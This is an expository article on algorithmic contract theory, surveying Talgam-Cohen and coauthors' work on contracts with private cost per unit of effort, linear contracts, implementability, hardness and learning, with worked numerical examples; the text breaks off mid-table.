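# Inbal Talgam-Cohen's work on contracts with private agent types and linear contracts

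## Paying for hidden effort when the agent's cost is private

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how a principal should pay an agent for work the principal cannot observe. In *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*, Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2021) start with the example of a brand that wants an influencer to post sponsored content on a social media platform. The brand can see how well the post does but not how much effort went into it, and the results are a poor guide to effort because a careful post may flop and a careless one may take off. The brand also doesn't know the influencer's cost of effort, which depends on what else the influencer could do with the time.

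Economists have mostly studied these two gaps separately, as moral hazard when the agent's action is hidden and as adverse selection when his type is hidden. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) divides the field this way and uses the influencer as an example of moral hazard alone. When both problems are present, each makes the other worse. Pay high enough to motivate an influencer with high costs is more than one with low costs needs, so the low-cost influencer has good reason to pretend his costs are high. The brand can try to tell the two apart only through payments tied to results that neither influencer fully controls.

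Inbal Talgam-Cohen is a computer scientist who also has a law degree. Her main field is algorithmic game theory. According to Tel Aviv University's page *Prof. Inbal Talgam Cohen*, she was appointed at the Technion in Haifa in 2018 and at Tel Aviv in 2023. She wrote the 2021 paper with Tal Alon of the Technion and Paul Dütting of Google Research, and it appeared at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). Yingkai Li, thanked for comments in its acknowledgements, became the fourth author of the sequel, *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022). They first posted the sequel in November 2022, presented it at EC in 2023, and revised it in March 2025 under a new title, *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty*. The two papers share a model and read as one project, and Alon (2023) presented them that way in a talk, *Contract Design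 Under Uncertainty*, while still a doctoral student.

### The model

The agent picks one of n + 1 actions, numbered 0 to n. Action i takes γᵢ units of effort and leads to outcome j with probability Fᵢⱼ. Outcome j gives the principal a reward rⱼ, so her average reward from action i is Rᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ rⱼ. The model leaves out actions that take more effort and bring in less, so more effort always means a higher average reward.

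Agents differ only in c, their cost per unit of effort. Action i takes γᵢ units of effort, so an agent of type c bears a cost of γᵢc for taking it. The principal knows the distribution G from which c is drawn, but only the agent knows c itself. The effort levels, the rewards and the probability of each outcome under each action are all common knowledge.

Types in this model differ only in how much effort costs them. Any two agents who take the same action face the same odds, so the model does not cover a gifted influencer who gets more views from the same hour of work. The model also assumes that the principal knows the exact probability of each outcome under each action, which a real brand rarely would. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) lists the dependence on such exact inputs among the drawbacks of optimal contracts.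 In the 2025 revision of the second paper, Alon and colleagues relax the model for part of their results by replacing the product γᵢc with a more general cost function under which extra effort still costs high types more.

A contract sets a payment for each outcome. Payments cannot depend directly on the agent's action, because the principal never sees it. They also cannot be negative, which economists call limited liability, so the agent never pays the principal. Without this rule the problem would often be too easy. A principal who knew the agent's type could sell him the whole project for an up-front fee. Because he would keep every reward, he would choose the action that is best overall, and she would collect the entire gain through the fee. In practice, few influencers could or would buy a marketing campaign on those terms.

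The agent can also opt out by taking action 0, which requires no effort and always produces outcome 0. This outcome is worth nothing to the principal, and no other action produces it, so she can tell when he has done nothing, though she cannot tell one costly action from another. Because doing nothing is free and payments are never negative, no agent has to end up worse off for dealing with her.

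The principal and the agent are both risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoffs. Some of the older literature assumes the agent is risk averse, so tying his pay to luck is costly in itself. In this model the friction comes from limited liability instead.

Play runs as follows.

1. The principal commits to a menu, which is a set of contracts, one for each type the agent might report.
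2. The agent, who knows his type c, reports a type c′. The report may be false. It fixes the contract that applies to him.
3. He chooses an action i and bears the cost γᵢc.
4. The outcome j occurs. The principal collects rⱼ and pays what the chosen contract lists for j.

Let Tᵢ be the average payment for action i under the chosen contract. The agent's expected utility is Tᵢ − γᵢc, and the principal's, which is her revenue, is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. The payment cancels when these are added, so their sum is Rᵢ − γᵢc, the welfare from the action. The contract therefore influences how much welfare there is, through the agent's choice of action, and determines how the two parties divide it.

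### Menus, truthful reports and commissions

Along with the menu, the principal has an allocation rule, which assigns an action x(c) to each type c. An auctioneer can carry out an allocation by handing over the goods, but here x(c) is only a recommendation, which the agent will follow if the payments make it worthwhile.

A menu together with an allocation rule is incentive compatible if every type does best by reporting truthfully and then taking the recommended action. This condition must rule out lying and shirking together as well as separately, since an agent may claim to be another type and then take an action that the plan recommends to nobody. An allocation rule is implementable if some set of payments makes it incentive compatible. By convention, an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers. The usual justification is that a tiny change in the payments would make the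 agent strictly prefer that action.

The principal can do as well with a truthful menu as with any other. If agents would misreport their types in predictable ways under some other menu, she could instead ask each agent for his true type and give him the contract he would have got by lying. Roger Myerson proved this in 1982 for problems that combine private information with hidden action, and Alon and colleagues rely on it in 2021.

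Screening means offering different contracts so that agents reveal their types by which one they choose. The simplest kind of contract, a linear contract or commission, doesn't allow this. It pays the agent a fixed share α of whatever reward the principal receives. His expected utility from action i is αRᵢ − γᵢc, which rises with α for any action that earns a reward, whatever his type. If the principal offers a menu of commissions, every agent who intends to work therefore takes the highest one, so she could offer that one alone. The question in the second paper is whether she loses much by giving up screening.

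### Four neighbouring problems

The model combines two classic ones, and it reduces to one of them when either the agent's type or his action is no longer hidden. If there is only one possible type, the principal knows the agent's cost and only his action is hidden, which is the problem Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart analysed in 1983. If instead each action leads with certainty to a different reward, the principal can infer the action from the reward and only the type is hidden. The agent is then a seller with a private cost who can supply a service at several levels, and the principal is a buyer running a procurement auction. Myerson's auction theory of 1981 covers that case. Each theory has a condition for which plans can work, and the 2021 paper looks for a single condition that covers both.

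Types can also be richer than one number. Yang Cai, Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg studied such types in 2013 in mechanism design, where actions are not hidden. Guru Guruganesh, Jon Schneider and Joshua Wang did so in 2021 with hidden actions. Their setting is close to a mirror image of this one. There the costs are public, and the agent's private type is the whole table of odds that links his actions to outcomes. The 2021 paper arranges all of this in a grid:

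| | Known action | Hidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Known type | Trivial | Grossman and Hart |
| Hidden type, one number | Myerson | Alon and colleagues |
| Hidden type, many numbers | Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg | Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang |

In auctions, types made of one number often allow good algorithms for problems that are otherwise intractable, which is the reason for studying such types in contracts. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) treats the one-number model as a special case of contracts with types, in which the type only scales the cost.

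The border between the two lower rows is less sharp than it looks in the grid. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, study agents who privately know both their cost of doing a task and their chance of succeeding at it. An agent either works or does not, and gets paid only for success. He works when the payment times his chance of success covers his cost, so the two private numbers affect his behaviour only through one number, the ratio of cost to chance. The principal's profit still depends separately on the chance of success.

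### A worked example

The 2021 paper carries one small example throughout. There are four actions and three outcomes, with rewards of 0, 10 and 30.

| Action | Effort | Outcome | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | always 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | always 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 or 30, equally likely | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | always 30 | 30 |

The agent's cost per unit of effort is 1 or 4, with equal probability. His action is hidden, so the principal cannot tell from a reward of 30 whether the agent took action 3 or took action 2 and got lucky.

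Alon and colleagues propose a menu of two contracts as a possible solution, but don't claim it is the best. An agent who reports type 1, the stronger type, gets 14 if the reward is 30 and nothing otherwise, and is advised to take action 3. An agent who reports type 4 gets 4 if the reward is 10 and nothing otherwise, and is advised to take action 1, which is easier.

To check that the menu is incentive compatible, one works out what each type would earn, after costs, from every combination of report and action:

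| True type and report | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 reports 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 | **4** |
| Type 1 reports 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −10 |
| Type 4 reports 4 | 0 | **0** | −10 | −40 |
| Type 4 reports 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 | −26 |

The bold entries are the ones the principal wants. If a type 1 agent reports his type truthfully and takes action 3, he gets 14 − 10 = 4. His best lie is to claim type 4 and take action 1, which gets him 4 − 1 = 3. If he reports truthfully but takes action 2, he is paid 14 half the time, or 7 on average, and after a cost of 3 he again gets 4. He breaks this tie in the principal's favor by taking action 3, which earns the principal 30 − 14 = 16, compared with 20 − 7 = 13 from action 2.

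Type 4 just breaks even on action 1, so he too is indifferent between following the plan and doing nothing. He is not tempted by the payment of 14, because he could get it for certain only by spending 40 on effort, and action 2 would cost him 12 for an average payment of 7.

So both types follow the plan. The principal keeps 16 from the first and 10 − 4 = 6 from the second, and she earns ½ · 16 + ½ · 6 = 11 on average.

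The principal earns more here by screening. If she had to offer both types the same contract, she could make at most 10, for example by paying 4 for the middle outcome and 8 for the top one. Type 4 would still take action 1, but type 1 would take action 2 instead of action 3. Getting type 1 to take action 3 under a shared contract would cost 18, because the payment of 4 for the middle outcome makes action 2 more attractive to him.

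The same example shows how much each kind of hidden information reduces the principal's profit. If she knew the agent's type and could see his action, she could pay him exactly his cost and keep all the welfare. She would get 20 from type 1, who would take action 3, and 8 from type 4, who would take action 2, for an average of 14. Her best average would fall to 12.5 if she knew the type but could not see the action, and to 11.5 if she could see the action but did not know the type. She would get the 11.5 by paying 13 for action 3 and 4 for action 1.

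Of the 14 that type 1 earns under the menu, 13 covers his cost of 10 plus the 3 he could always make by pretending to be type 4. He gets the other 1 because the principal can't see his action. At 13, he would report his type truthfully but then take action 2, for an average gain of 3.5 instead of 3.

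## Which plans of action can be paid for

Before looking for the most profitable menu of contracts, the principal needs to know which allocation rules a menu can implement. Economists already had a test for each half of the problem.

If only the agent's type is hidden, a plan must satisfy Myerson's monotonicity, which means that agents with lower costs never get less demanding actions. Suppose the brand wants type 1 to spend 1 unit of effort and type 4 to spend 3. Type 4 needs at least 8 in extra pay for the two extra units. Type 1 could supply them for 2, so he would claim to be type 4 and take the harder job. In an auction, monotonicity is also sufficient, because every monotone rule has payments that make truthful reporting each bidder's best choice.

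If only the action is hidden, Grossman and Hart's test is that the principal can induce an action unless some mix of the other actions gives the same odds of every outcome for less effort on average. The agent would earn the same average pay from such a mix under any contract, with less effort, so he would never choose the action she wanted. In the running example, action 2 leads to rewards of 10 and 30 with equal odds. The agent could get the same odds by tossing a coin to choose between actions 1 and 3, but that would take 5.5 units of effort on average, while action 2 takes 3. The principal can therefore get action 2 from an agent of either type if she knows which type he is.

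### A single test

Alon and colleagues found in 2021 that both tests are special cases of one. Their version uses a deviation plan, which gives each type c a probability λ(c, c′, k) of reporting c′ and taking action k. For each type these probabilities add up to 1. An allocation rule x is implementable exactly when no deviation plan meets both of these conditions:

1. **Same outcomes.** For every type c, the agents who report c under the plan produce, taken together, the same odds of each outcome as an honest type c who takes action x(c). In symbols, Σ λ(c′, c, k) Fₖⱼ ≥ Fₓ₍c₎ⱼ for every outcome j, where the sum runs over true types c′ and actions k. The probabilities on the two sides have the same total once they are added over all types and outcomes, so the inequality can only hold as an equality.
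2. **Lower cost.** The plan costs the agents less in total than honesty does: Σ λ(c, c′, k) γₖc < Σ γₓ₍c₎c.

Every type counts equally in these sums, however rare it is. The distribution G affects how much the principal earns from a rule, but not whether she can implement it.

With a single type, the agent has no other type to impersonate, and the theorem reduces to Grossman and Hart's test. If instead each action has its own distinct outcome, a deviation plan can match the outcomes only by reassigning the same actions among the types. Reassigning them lowers the total cost only if a high-cost type was doing more than a low-cost one, so the theorem reduces to monotonicity.

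Monotonicity is still necessary when both the agent's type and action are hidden, because two types can always swap both their reports and their actions. The plan that gave 1 unit of effort to type 1 and 3 units to type 4 has a total cost of 1 · 1 + 3 · 4 = 13. Swapping lowers the total to 3 · 1 + 1 · 4 = 7, and the principal sees the same outcomes she would have seen from honest agents.

The proof treats the search for payments as a linear program, which means choosing numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The unknowns are the payments for each outcome in each type's contract, and none may be negative. For every true type c, report c′ and action k there is one inequality:

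Tᶜ(x(c)) − γₓ₍c₎c ≥ Tᶜ′(k) − γₖc

Here Tᶜ(k) is the average payment for action k under the contract for type c. The left side is what the agent gets by following the plan, and the right side is what he gets from that deviation. We only need to know whether any payments satisfy every inequality in the list, so the program has no objective to maximise.

One way to prove that no payments satisfy the inequalities is to multiply some of the inequalities by non-negative weights and add them up, so that the payments cancel and leave a false statement about costs. These weights form a deviation plan, whose first condition makes the payments cancel and whose second makes the remaining statement false. Conversely, by the duality theorem of linear programming, if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces such a contradiction. So if no deviation plan defeats a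 rule, some payments implement it. A computer can run this check quickly, and the algorithm for finding the best menu depends on that.

### When a monotone rule fails

Alon and colleagues show that, in the running example, no menu of contracts can get both types to take action 2. This holds even though the principal could get either type alone to take it, and the rule that assigns action 2 to both types is monotone, since neither type works less than the other.

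In their deviation plan, type 1 takes action 3 and type 4 takes action 1, and each reports 1 or 4 with equal probability. Whichever type is reported, the reward is 30 half the time and 10 half the time, as it would be under action 2. The honest plan costs 3 · 1 + 3 · 4 = 15 and the deviation plan costs 10 · 1 + 1 · 4 = 14. Let A₁ and A₄ be the average payments for action 2 under the two contracts. Adding the inequalities with the plan's weights gives A₁ + A₄ − 15 ≥ A₁ + A₄ − 14, which no payments can satisfy.

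The menu breaks down even if the agents don't coordinate. The two contracts must pay the same average amount A for action 2, since otherwise both types would report whichever type got more. Under the contract for type 4, an agent of that type who drops from action 2 to action 1 saves 8 in effort and loses half the gap between the payments for the top and middle outcomes. To keep him at action 2, the gap must be at least 16, so the top payment is at least A + 8. Type 1 can then claim to be type 4, take action 3 and keep at least A + 8 − 10 = A − 2, which is more than the A − 3 he would get by reporting honestly.

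This is a double deviation, because type 1 must both lie about his type and take an action that the principal recommended to nobody. Lying alone gains him nothing, since both contracts pay A for action 2. The principal could stop him from switching actions under his own contract by keeping the gap between 4 and 14. After lying, he works harder than she wanted so that he can collect a bonus meant to keep another type from slacking.

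With this technology, any two types can share action 2 only if the gap is at least 4 times the higher cost and at most 14 times the lower one. The higher cost can therefore be at most 3.5 times the lower. Types 1 and 4 slightly exceed this limit, since their costs differ by a factor of 4.

### A continuum of types

When c can take any value in an interval, there are infinitely many types to check. But every implementable rule is monotone and the number of actions is finite, so the rule must assign the same action to all types between one breakpoint and the next. An agent at a breakpoint must be indifferent between the contracts on either side of it. If he strictly preferred one, agents just on the other side of the breakpoint would prefer it too, and would misreport their types to get it.

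Within a step, the agent with the lowest cost is most tempted to deviate to more effort, and the agent with the highest cost is most tempted to deviate to less, so it is enough to check the two ends. Alon and colleagues split each interior breakpoint into two copies, one for the step on each side, and apply the same kind of linear program to this finite list.

In *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty*, Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022) give another version of the test that uses the agent's utility instead of deviation plans. Let u(c) be the utility of an honest agent of type c. As c rises slightly, his utility falls by the increase in c times his effort, so the slope of u at c is −γₓ₍c₎. Under a monotone rule, effort falls as c rises, so u is convex, steep at first and then flatter.

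In a procurement auction, each option on the menu fixes a level of service and a price, so its value to an agent is a straight line in the agent's cost c. A straight line that touches a convex curve without crossing it stays below the curve everywhere, so no type gains by choosing another type's option, and monotonicity is enough. With hidden action, a contract leaves the effort to the agent, and a low-cost type would work harder under it than a high-cost type. The contract's value is therefore the highest of several straight lines, one for each action, which is a convex curve. A convex curve can touch a second one at one value of c and rise above it elsewhere, so a type may gain by choosing another type's contract even when monotonicity holds.

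The exact condition, integral monotonicity, rules this out. A rule is implementable if and only if every type c has a contract that makes him choose x(c) and that satisfies

∫ (γₓ₍z₎ − γᵢ₍z₎) dz ≤ 0, integrated from c to c′, for every type c′

where i(z) is the action that type z would take if he claimed to be type c. When c′ is below c, the integral runs backwards. Between c and any lower type, agents must then exert at least as much effort in total under the plan as they would under the contract for c. Between c and any higher type, they must exert at most as much.

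The failed plan violates the condition by exactly the amount that type 1 gains from his double deviation. Suppose the plan assigns action 2 to every type between 1 and 4, and the contract for type 4 has the minimum gap of 16. Under that contract, agents with costs below 8/7 would prefer action 3, which takes 7 more units of effort than action 2. This range of types is 1/7 wide, so the violation is 7 · 1/7 = 1.

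*Who and How?*, a later paper by Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), uses similar ideas to characterise incentive compatibility when the hidden action is flexible. In this literature, "flexible" means that the agent chooses the probabilities of the outcomes instead of picking from a short list of actions. The paper's mechanisms specify an action for each type even after a false report, and its condition for incentive compatibility is a generalised form of integral monotonicity.

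### What an implementable plan costs

Once a rule passes the test, the rest of Myerson's theory goes through almost unchanged. Let c̄ be the highest possible cost. Since u falls at the rate γₓ₍c₎, adding up the slope from c to c̄ gives

u(c) = u(c̄) + ∫ γₓ₍z₎ dz, integrated from c to c̄.

An agent's average pay is his utility plus his cost of effort. For type c this is

T(c) = γₓ₍c₎c + ∫ γₓ₍z₎ dz + u(c̄), with the integral again from c to c̄.

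This formula is the payment identity. The first term repays the agent's effort. The integral is what he could have gained by posing as a type with a higher cost, and it grows with the effort the plan assigns to those types. The allocation rule determines average pay up to the constant u(c̄), but not how pay varies between good and bad outcomes. The principal has to choose that variation to deal with hidden action.

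To find her revenue, she averages this pay over all types. The effort assigned to type z enters the pay of every agent with a cost below z, and these make up a share G(z) of all agents. The average of the integral is therefore ∫ γₓ₍z₎G(z) dz over the whole range of types. Dividing and multiplying by the density g turns this into an average over types of γₓ₍c₎G(c)/g(c), and so

revenue = average of [Rₓ₍c₎ − φ(c)γₓ₍c₎] − u(c̄), where φ(c) = c + G(c)/g(c).

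The function φ is the virtual cost. For a unit of effort from type c, the principal pays c in direct compensation, plus the extra pay she must then give every agent with a lower cost. This extra pay is large when many agents have costs below c and few have costs near it. The average in the revenue formula is the virtual welfare.

In auction theory, the designer can usually set u(c̄), the utility of the highest-cost type, to zero and ignore it. Alon and colleagues point out in the sequel that this isn't always possible here, because payments cannot be negative. Adding the same amount to every payment can raise negative payments to zero without changing incentives, but it also raises the utility of the highest-cost type. Some rules may be implementable only if an agent of that type gets more than he would for doing nothing.

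### Maximising virtual welfare

Using the revenue formula, the principal could at first ignore the hidden action and assign each type the action with the highest Rᵢ − φ(c)γᵢ. The principal would then look for payments that implement this rule, x*. If such payments exist and leave u(c̄) at zero, no menu can earn the principal more.

In 2021 Alon and colleagues proved that this works when costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and c̄. They also assumed that γᵢc̄ > Rᵢ for every costly action, which means that any work by the highest-cost type costs more than it yields. That type therefore does nothing under x* and can be left with nothing.

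The proof is by contradiction. If x* could not be implemented, there would be a deviation plan with the same outcomes and a lower total cost. The proof reassigns a thin slice of types next to each end of each step to the actions in that plan. Under a uniform distribution, slices of equal width hold equal numbers of agents, so the average reward doesn't fall. Virtual cost is 2c, so a lower total cost also means a lower total virtual cost. The altered rule would then have higher virtual welfare than x*, which is impossible because x* maximizes virtual welfare. The later paper has a simpler route to the same optimum, a commission of one half.

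The argument fails for other distributions because cost and virtual cost can rank plans differently. Alon and colleagues give an example with types 1 and 2 and an exponential distribution, for which φ(c) = c + eᶜ − 1. Efforts of 2 and 3 have a total cost of 8, compared with 9 for efforts of 7 and 1, but their total virtual cost is higher, at about 30.6 compared with 27.4. The proof therefore doesn't carry over, though the result may still hold.

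They left open whether the shortcut works for all regular distributions, those whose virtual cost never falls as c rises. In case regularity was not enough, they proposed also assuming diminishing returns, meaning that each step up to a harder action adds less reward per extra unit of effort. This was a reasonable assumption to try because it guarantees that the principal can induce every action when she knows the agent's type.

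### The counterexample

The answer is no. In the follow-up paper, Alon and colleagues keep the outcome probabilities of the running example but change the efforts to 0, 1, 3 and 5.5 and the rewards to 0, 100 and 300. About 87% of agents have costs between 0 and 1, and the rest are split equally between the ranges from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 10. Costs are spread evenly within each range.

| Cost c | Virtual cost φ(c) | Action under x* |
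|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2c | 3 |
| 1 to 4 | 2c + 39 | 2 |
| 4 to 9 | 2c + 82 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | 2c + 82 | 0 |

Virtual cost jumps from 2 to 41 at c = 1. Agents just above that point are rare, and any effort assigned to them raises the pay of the large group below. (The paper's own calculation has a slip here. The virtual welfare of action 3 for costs between 1 and 4 should be 85.5 − 11c, where the paper has −14.5 − 11c. Action 2 is still the best choice throughout that range, at 83 − 6c.)

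The rule x* is monotone, but it assigns action 2 to everyone with a cost between 1 and 4. An agent with a cost close to 4 will stay at action 2 only if his contract pays about 16 more for the top outcome than for the middle one. However, a gap above 5 would lead type 1 to claim that contract and take action 3. With a gap of 16, he would gain 5.5 by doing so, compared with 1 in the running example, because action 3 now takes much less effort.

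The example is regular, because virtual cost rises throughout. It also has diminishing returns, because the three increases in effort add rewards of 100, 50 and 40 per extra unit. So the two conditions proposed in 2021 are not enough. The example violates the separate assumption about the highest-cost type, whose cost for action 1 is only 10 against a reward of 100. But that assumption was meant to ensure that he does nothing, and he does nothing here anyway. Extending the last stretch of the density to costs above 100 would satisfy the assumption without changing any virtual cost below 10.

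The same actions and rewards cause no problem when costs are uniformly distributed. Action 2 maximises virtual welfare when virtual cost is between 40 and 50. If φ(c) = 2c, this holds for agents with costs between 20 and 25. The gap must be at least 4 times the highest cost in this group and at most 5 times the lowest, and a gap of 100 meets both limits exactly. In the counterexample, the distribution makes the highest cost in the group four times the lowest, so no gap can meet both limits.

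### Separating the two problems

Economists have also looked for conditions under which double deviations do no harm. Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels (2024), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, propose a method they call decoupling. It first treats each type as known and finds the cheapest way to induce each action while leaving the agent a given level of utility. It then uses these costs in a pure screening problem, as if the action were visible. If the resulting menu is still incentive compatible when the agent can both lie and change his action, it is optimal for the combined problem, and known results about each separate problem carry over. The paper gives simple tests for this condition and an algorithm that computes and checks the decoupled menu.

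The first step matters more in their setting than it would in Alon and colleagues' model, because the agent is risk-averse and so dislikes uncertain pay for its own sake (Chade 2017, an earlier version of *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*). Decoupling gives conditions under which a particular menu is optimal, while the 2021 theorem can be used to test whether suitable payments exist for any given rule, but not to find the best rule.

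In their 2021 survey of related work, Alon and colleagues note that an earlier draft by Chade and Swinkels assumed a continuum of actions and the monotone likelihood ratio property, under which better outcomes become relatively more likely as effort rises. The counterexample also has this property, but with only four actions. So the property alone does not guarantee that a plan chosen as if the action were visible can be implemented with payments when the action is hidden.

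## How hard the best menu is to find, and how it behaves

The linear program in the last section finds payments that work for a given allocation rule. If it minimizes the average payment, it finds the cheapest menu for that rule. The principal could solve it for every possible rule and keep the most profitable menu, but with n actions and |C| types there are about n^|C| rules.

In 2021, Alon and colleagues shortened the search by considering only monotone rules, since every implementable rule is monotone. A monotone rule is determined by how many types take each action, so there are about |C|^n of them. With 20 types and four actions, only 1,771 of about 1.1 trillion rules are monotone.

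In the running example, 10 of the 16 rules are monotone, which is few enough to work out by hand:

| Action for type 1 | Action for type 4 | Highest average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | not implementable |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | **11** |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | −26 |

So the menu from the worked example is in fact the best.

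The search takes polynomial time if the number of actions is fixed, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It soon becomes impractical again if the number of actions grows too, since 20 types and 20 actions already allow almost 69 billion monotone rules.

Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang proved in 2021 that when types consist of many numbers, the problem is APX-hard even with a fixed number of actions. No polynomial-time algorithm can then get arbitrarily close to the best revenue unless P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think this is false. The contrast suggested that the problem might be easy for one-number types, and Alon and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm exists for that case with any number of actions.

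### Packing many numbers into one

Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024) later largely ended that hope with *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design*, which shows how to turn any problem whose types are described by several numbers into one whose types differ only in their cost per unit of effort. They can convert any menu that earns a certain share of the best possible revenue in the new problem into one that earns almost the same share in the original.

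The new problem contains a separate copy of the n actions for each of the K original types, plus one extra action, outcome and type. Because every agent in a one-number problem can take every action, with the same odds as anyone else, Castiglioni and colleagues use numbers that grow or shrink exponentially to keep each type to its own copy.

Suppose, for example, that type k has a cost of 1000^k per unit of effort. The actions in copy k take about 1000^(−2k) units of effort and earn a reward of 1 with probability of about 1000^(−k). If type k takes an action from his own copy, his cost is roughly in line with what he produces. An action from copy k − 1 would cost him about a thousand times what it produces, and one from copy k + 1 would produce a thousandth as much as his own. High-cost types are correspondingly more common, so each type still matters to the principal's revenue. In the actual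 construction, some agents still choose actions from other copies, and much of the proof shows that the principal loses almost nothing from this when she converts the solution back.

Known hardness results for many-number types therefore also apply to one-number types. For any fixed percentage, it is NP-hard to find a menu that earns at least that percentage of the best revenue, even if the distribution of types is regular. If the principal has to offer all K types the same contract, it is NP-hard to guarantee much more than 1/K of what the best such contract earns.

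The 2021 algorithm is fast only when the number of actions stays fixed. It still works, because the reduction adds actions, turning a problem with 3 actions and 100 types into one with 301 actions. In auction design, researchers believe that no comparable reduction from many numbers to one exists.

### Coming within a fixed amount

These hardness results concern achieving a given share of the best revenue. In *Single-dimensional Contract Design*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2025) instead seek revenue within a fixed amount ε of the best, when all rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. They study one contract for all types, not a menu, and give a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), which runs in polynomial time for any fixed ε but may become much slower as ε shrinks.

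Their method works because agents with similar costs have similar incentives, which need not be true when types are described by many numbers. It divides the range of costs into intervals of width δ, replaces each interval with one representative type, and finds the best contract for the representatives. A real agent may prefer a different action from his representative, but he gains at most δ by switching. To limit her loss from such switches, the principal gives him a small share α of the profit she would otherwise keep. He then switches only if doing so costs her at most δ/α, so her total loss is at most δ/α + α.

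The proof uses this argument twice, and with α = √δ the loss is at most 4√δ. The principal would need 10,000 intervals to guarantee a loss of at most 0.04, and the time bound grows like a power of n^10,000, so the scheme is of theoretical interest only.

A *fully* polynomial scheme (FPTAS) would also have to run in time polynomial in 1/ε. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that none exists unless P = NP. They start from set cover, the standard hard problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element. Each element becomes a type, and each set becomes an outcome that the principal can pay for. She makes the most from a type if she pays for a set that contains his element. Another type has no effort cost, and his preferred action has a small chance of leading to each of these outcomes, so every extra set she pays for costs her a little. The best contract therefore pays for the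 smallest collection of sets that covers every element. Bernasconi and colleagues expect the PTAS to extend to menus, but don't know whether the impossibility result does.

The PTAS is consistent with the reduction because the numbers in the reduction shrink so fast that even the best revenue is tiny. A principal who pays nothing and earns nothing is then within ε of the best revenue, although she gets 0% of it. Unless P = NP, many-number types have no additive PTAS, so no efficient reduction to one-number types could preserve additive guarantees.

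### Lotteries over contracts

The principal can sometimes earn more with a menu of lotteries. The agent picks a lottery, the principal draws a contract from it, and the agent sees this contract before choosing his action.

In the best ordinary menu for the running example, type 1 gets 4 by being honest and would get 3 by posing as type 4. The principal can therefore make type 4's deal a little more attractive without type 1 switching to it. She would like type 4 to take action 2, which would earn her 8 instead of 6. The cheapest contract that gets type 4 to do this pays 4 for the middle outcome and 20 for the top one. But type 1 could make 10 under that contract, so offering it outright would lower her average revenue to 9.

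Suppose that when an agent reports type 4, she gives him this contract with probability 1/7 and the old one otherwise. Type 1 would then make 1/7 · 10 + 6/7 · 3 = 4 on average by lying, which is no more than he gets honestly. Her revenue from type 4 rises from 6 to about 6.29, and her overall average rises from 11 to about 11.14. The payments have to be random for this to work, since Alon and colleagues showed in 2021 that randomising only the recommended action does not help.

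Lotteries also make the best menu easier to compute. Without them, the principal must choose exactly one action for each type, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of types. Lotteries let her choose probabilities instead, which can vary smoothly. If she treats each probability multiplied by its payment as a single unknown, the conditions on the menu become linear. Matteo Castiglioni, Alberto Marchesi and Nicola Gatti reduced the problem to a linear program in 2022, even for types described by several numbers. In practice, though, a lottery over contracts is harder to explain to an agent than a single contract, and he may not want his terms of pay to depend on a draw.

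### Learning the distribution of types

Bernasconi and colleagues also consider a principal who doesn't know how common each type is and meets a new agent in each of T rounds. She knows the effort levels and the odds of each outcome, but sees only the outcome of each round. Her regret is the total revenue she loses compared with offering the best contract from the start.

They give a method whose regret over T rounds grows roughly like T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4). A variant finds a contract within η of the best in about 1/η⁴ rounds, so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. Both bounds include factors polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes. Both hold when payments never exceed 1 and agents are not too concentrated in any narrow range of costs. The methods need relatively few rounds but a lot of computing time, and the hardness results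 nearly rule out a fast algorithm.

Bernasconi and colleagues contrast this with more general learning problems, where the known regret bounds are nearly proportional to T or exponential in the size of the problem. But much of the difficulty in those problems comes from not knowing how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) note in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* that the nearly proportional bound holds even with a single type of agent, because the principal must still learn these probabilities.

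In Dütting and colleagues' model, the principal sees the full types of a sample of agents. She needs about m/ε² samples, where m is the number of outcomes, to come within ε of the best contract with payments of at most 1, but only about 1/ε² for the best commission. If payments have no upper limit, no finite number of samples is enough. They also show that menus need more data than single contracts, because the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexibly a class of contracts can fit a sample, grows in proportion to the number of contracts on the menu.

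### When better agents bring in less

One would expect the principal to earn more if her agents might have lower costs, and in auctions with one-number types the corresponding claim is true. In the sequel, Alon and colleagues give an example in which she earns less. Besides doing nothing, the agent has three actions. Here δ is a tiny number, and the probabilities for outcomes A and B are approximate:

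| Action | Effort | Outcome A | Outcome B | Chance of a reward of 1/δ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25δ | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | δ | 1 |
| 3 | 1/δ | 0 | 1 | δ + δ² | 1 + δ |

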